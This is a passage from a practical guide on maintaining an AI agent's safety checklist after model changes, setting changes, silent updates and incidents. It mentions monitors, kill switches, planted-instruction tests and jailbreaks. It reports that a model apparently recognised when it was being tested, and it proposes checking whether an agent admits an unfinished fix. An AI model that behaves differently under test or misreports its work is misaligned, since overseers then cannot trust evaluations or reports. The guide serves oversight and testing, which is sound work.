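Suppose the example agent's builder replaces its model with a newer one from the same supplier. Ten items stay closed, because the bank's cap and the projects' rules don't depend on the model, and the harness adds the AI label to every message. The other eight reopen. The four behaviour items (10–13) need new runs. The monitor (15) may have alert thresholds that suit the old model, and a faster model could take more actions before the kill switch stops it (16). The harness needs an updated list of permitted models (17), and the agent returns to stage 1 (18).

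A model that is better on average may still be worse at something important. With GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, the tester would add a case to item 11 in which the agent can't finish a fix, then check whether it admits this to the maintainer. According to thezvi, OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 recognised when it was being tested. This makes a pass before launch weaker evidence and the early stages more important.

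Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model. One such setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much work a model does before answering. Help Net Security reports that in OpenAI's own test with prompts designed to cause errors, GPT-6.1 Terra made errors on 16.7% of prompts at low effort and 4.3% at maximum effort. A builder who lowers the setting to save money should therefore repeat the checklist's behaviour items.

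The supplier may also update a model without clear notice. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle, and later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". An operator should choose a fixed version of the model if the supplier offers one. Otherwise, the harness could run the same 20 test tasks every night. If an update made the agent fail a fifth of such tasks, one night's tests would have a 99% chance of showing the fault, but only a 33% chance if the agent failed 2% of them.

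A system can change without anyone modifying it, for example as the agent's memory fills with new material. The operator should therefore repeat the planted-instruction and long-run tests every few months, in addition to the regular drills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also advises organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy still suits the risk they are willing to accept.

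### Adding and removing items

After an incident, the operator should first ask which checklist item ought to have caught the fault. Suppose a maintainer closes a fault report and the example agent reopens it three times. Item 11 already covers rejection, so the tester adds this case to that item and the checklist stays at 18 items. OpenAI similarly tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) found in earlier testing periods, and also ran new automated attacks.

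The operator needs a new item only when no existing item covers the fault and the fault meets the earlier rule for choosing items. For example, if the agent exchanged hundreds of comments with another company's agent, the operator could add a blocking item that requires the harness to end any such exchange after three replies. A colleague could test it with a second automated account.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend prioritizing reviews of near misses, in which a safeguard was triggered or a person refused to approve an action.

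To keep the checklist usable, the operator could limit it to 20 items and require anyone who proposes another to remove one or merge two. An item can be removed when the agent no longer has the feature it covers, or when the release software checks the condition automatically. The person in charge should approve each removal and record the reason, because a builder could otherwise delete an inconvenient test.

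A long series of passes is a weaker reason to remove an item. Before removing one that has never failed, someone should create the fault in a test copy, for example by raising the card's limit, and see whether the tester notices. If the tester misses it, the check needs repair. Even if the tester catches it, the clean-record formula shows that an item with 20 passes in a row could still fail at up to 14% of launches, which is too often for a fault that could seriously harm someone.
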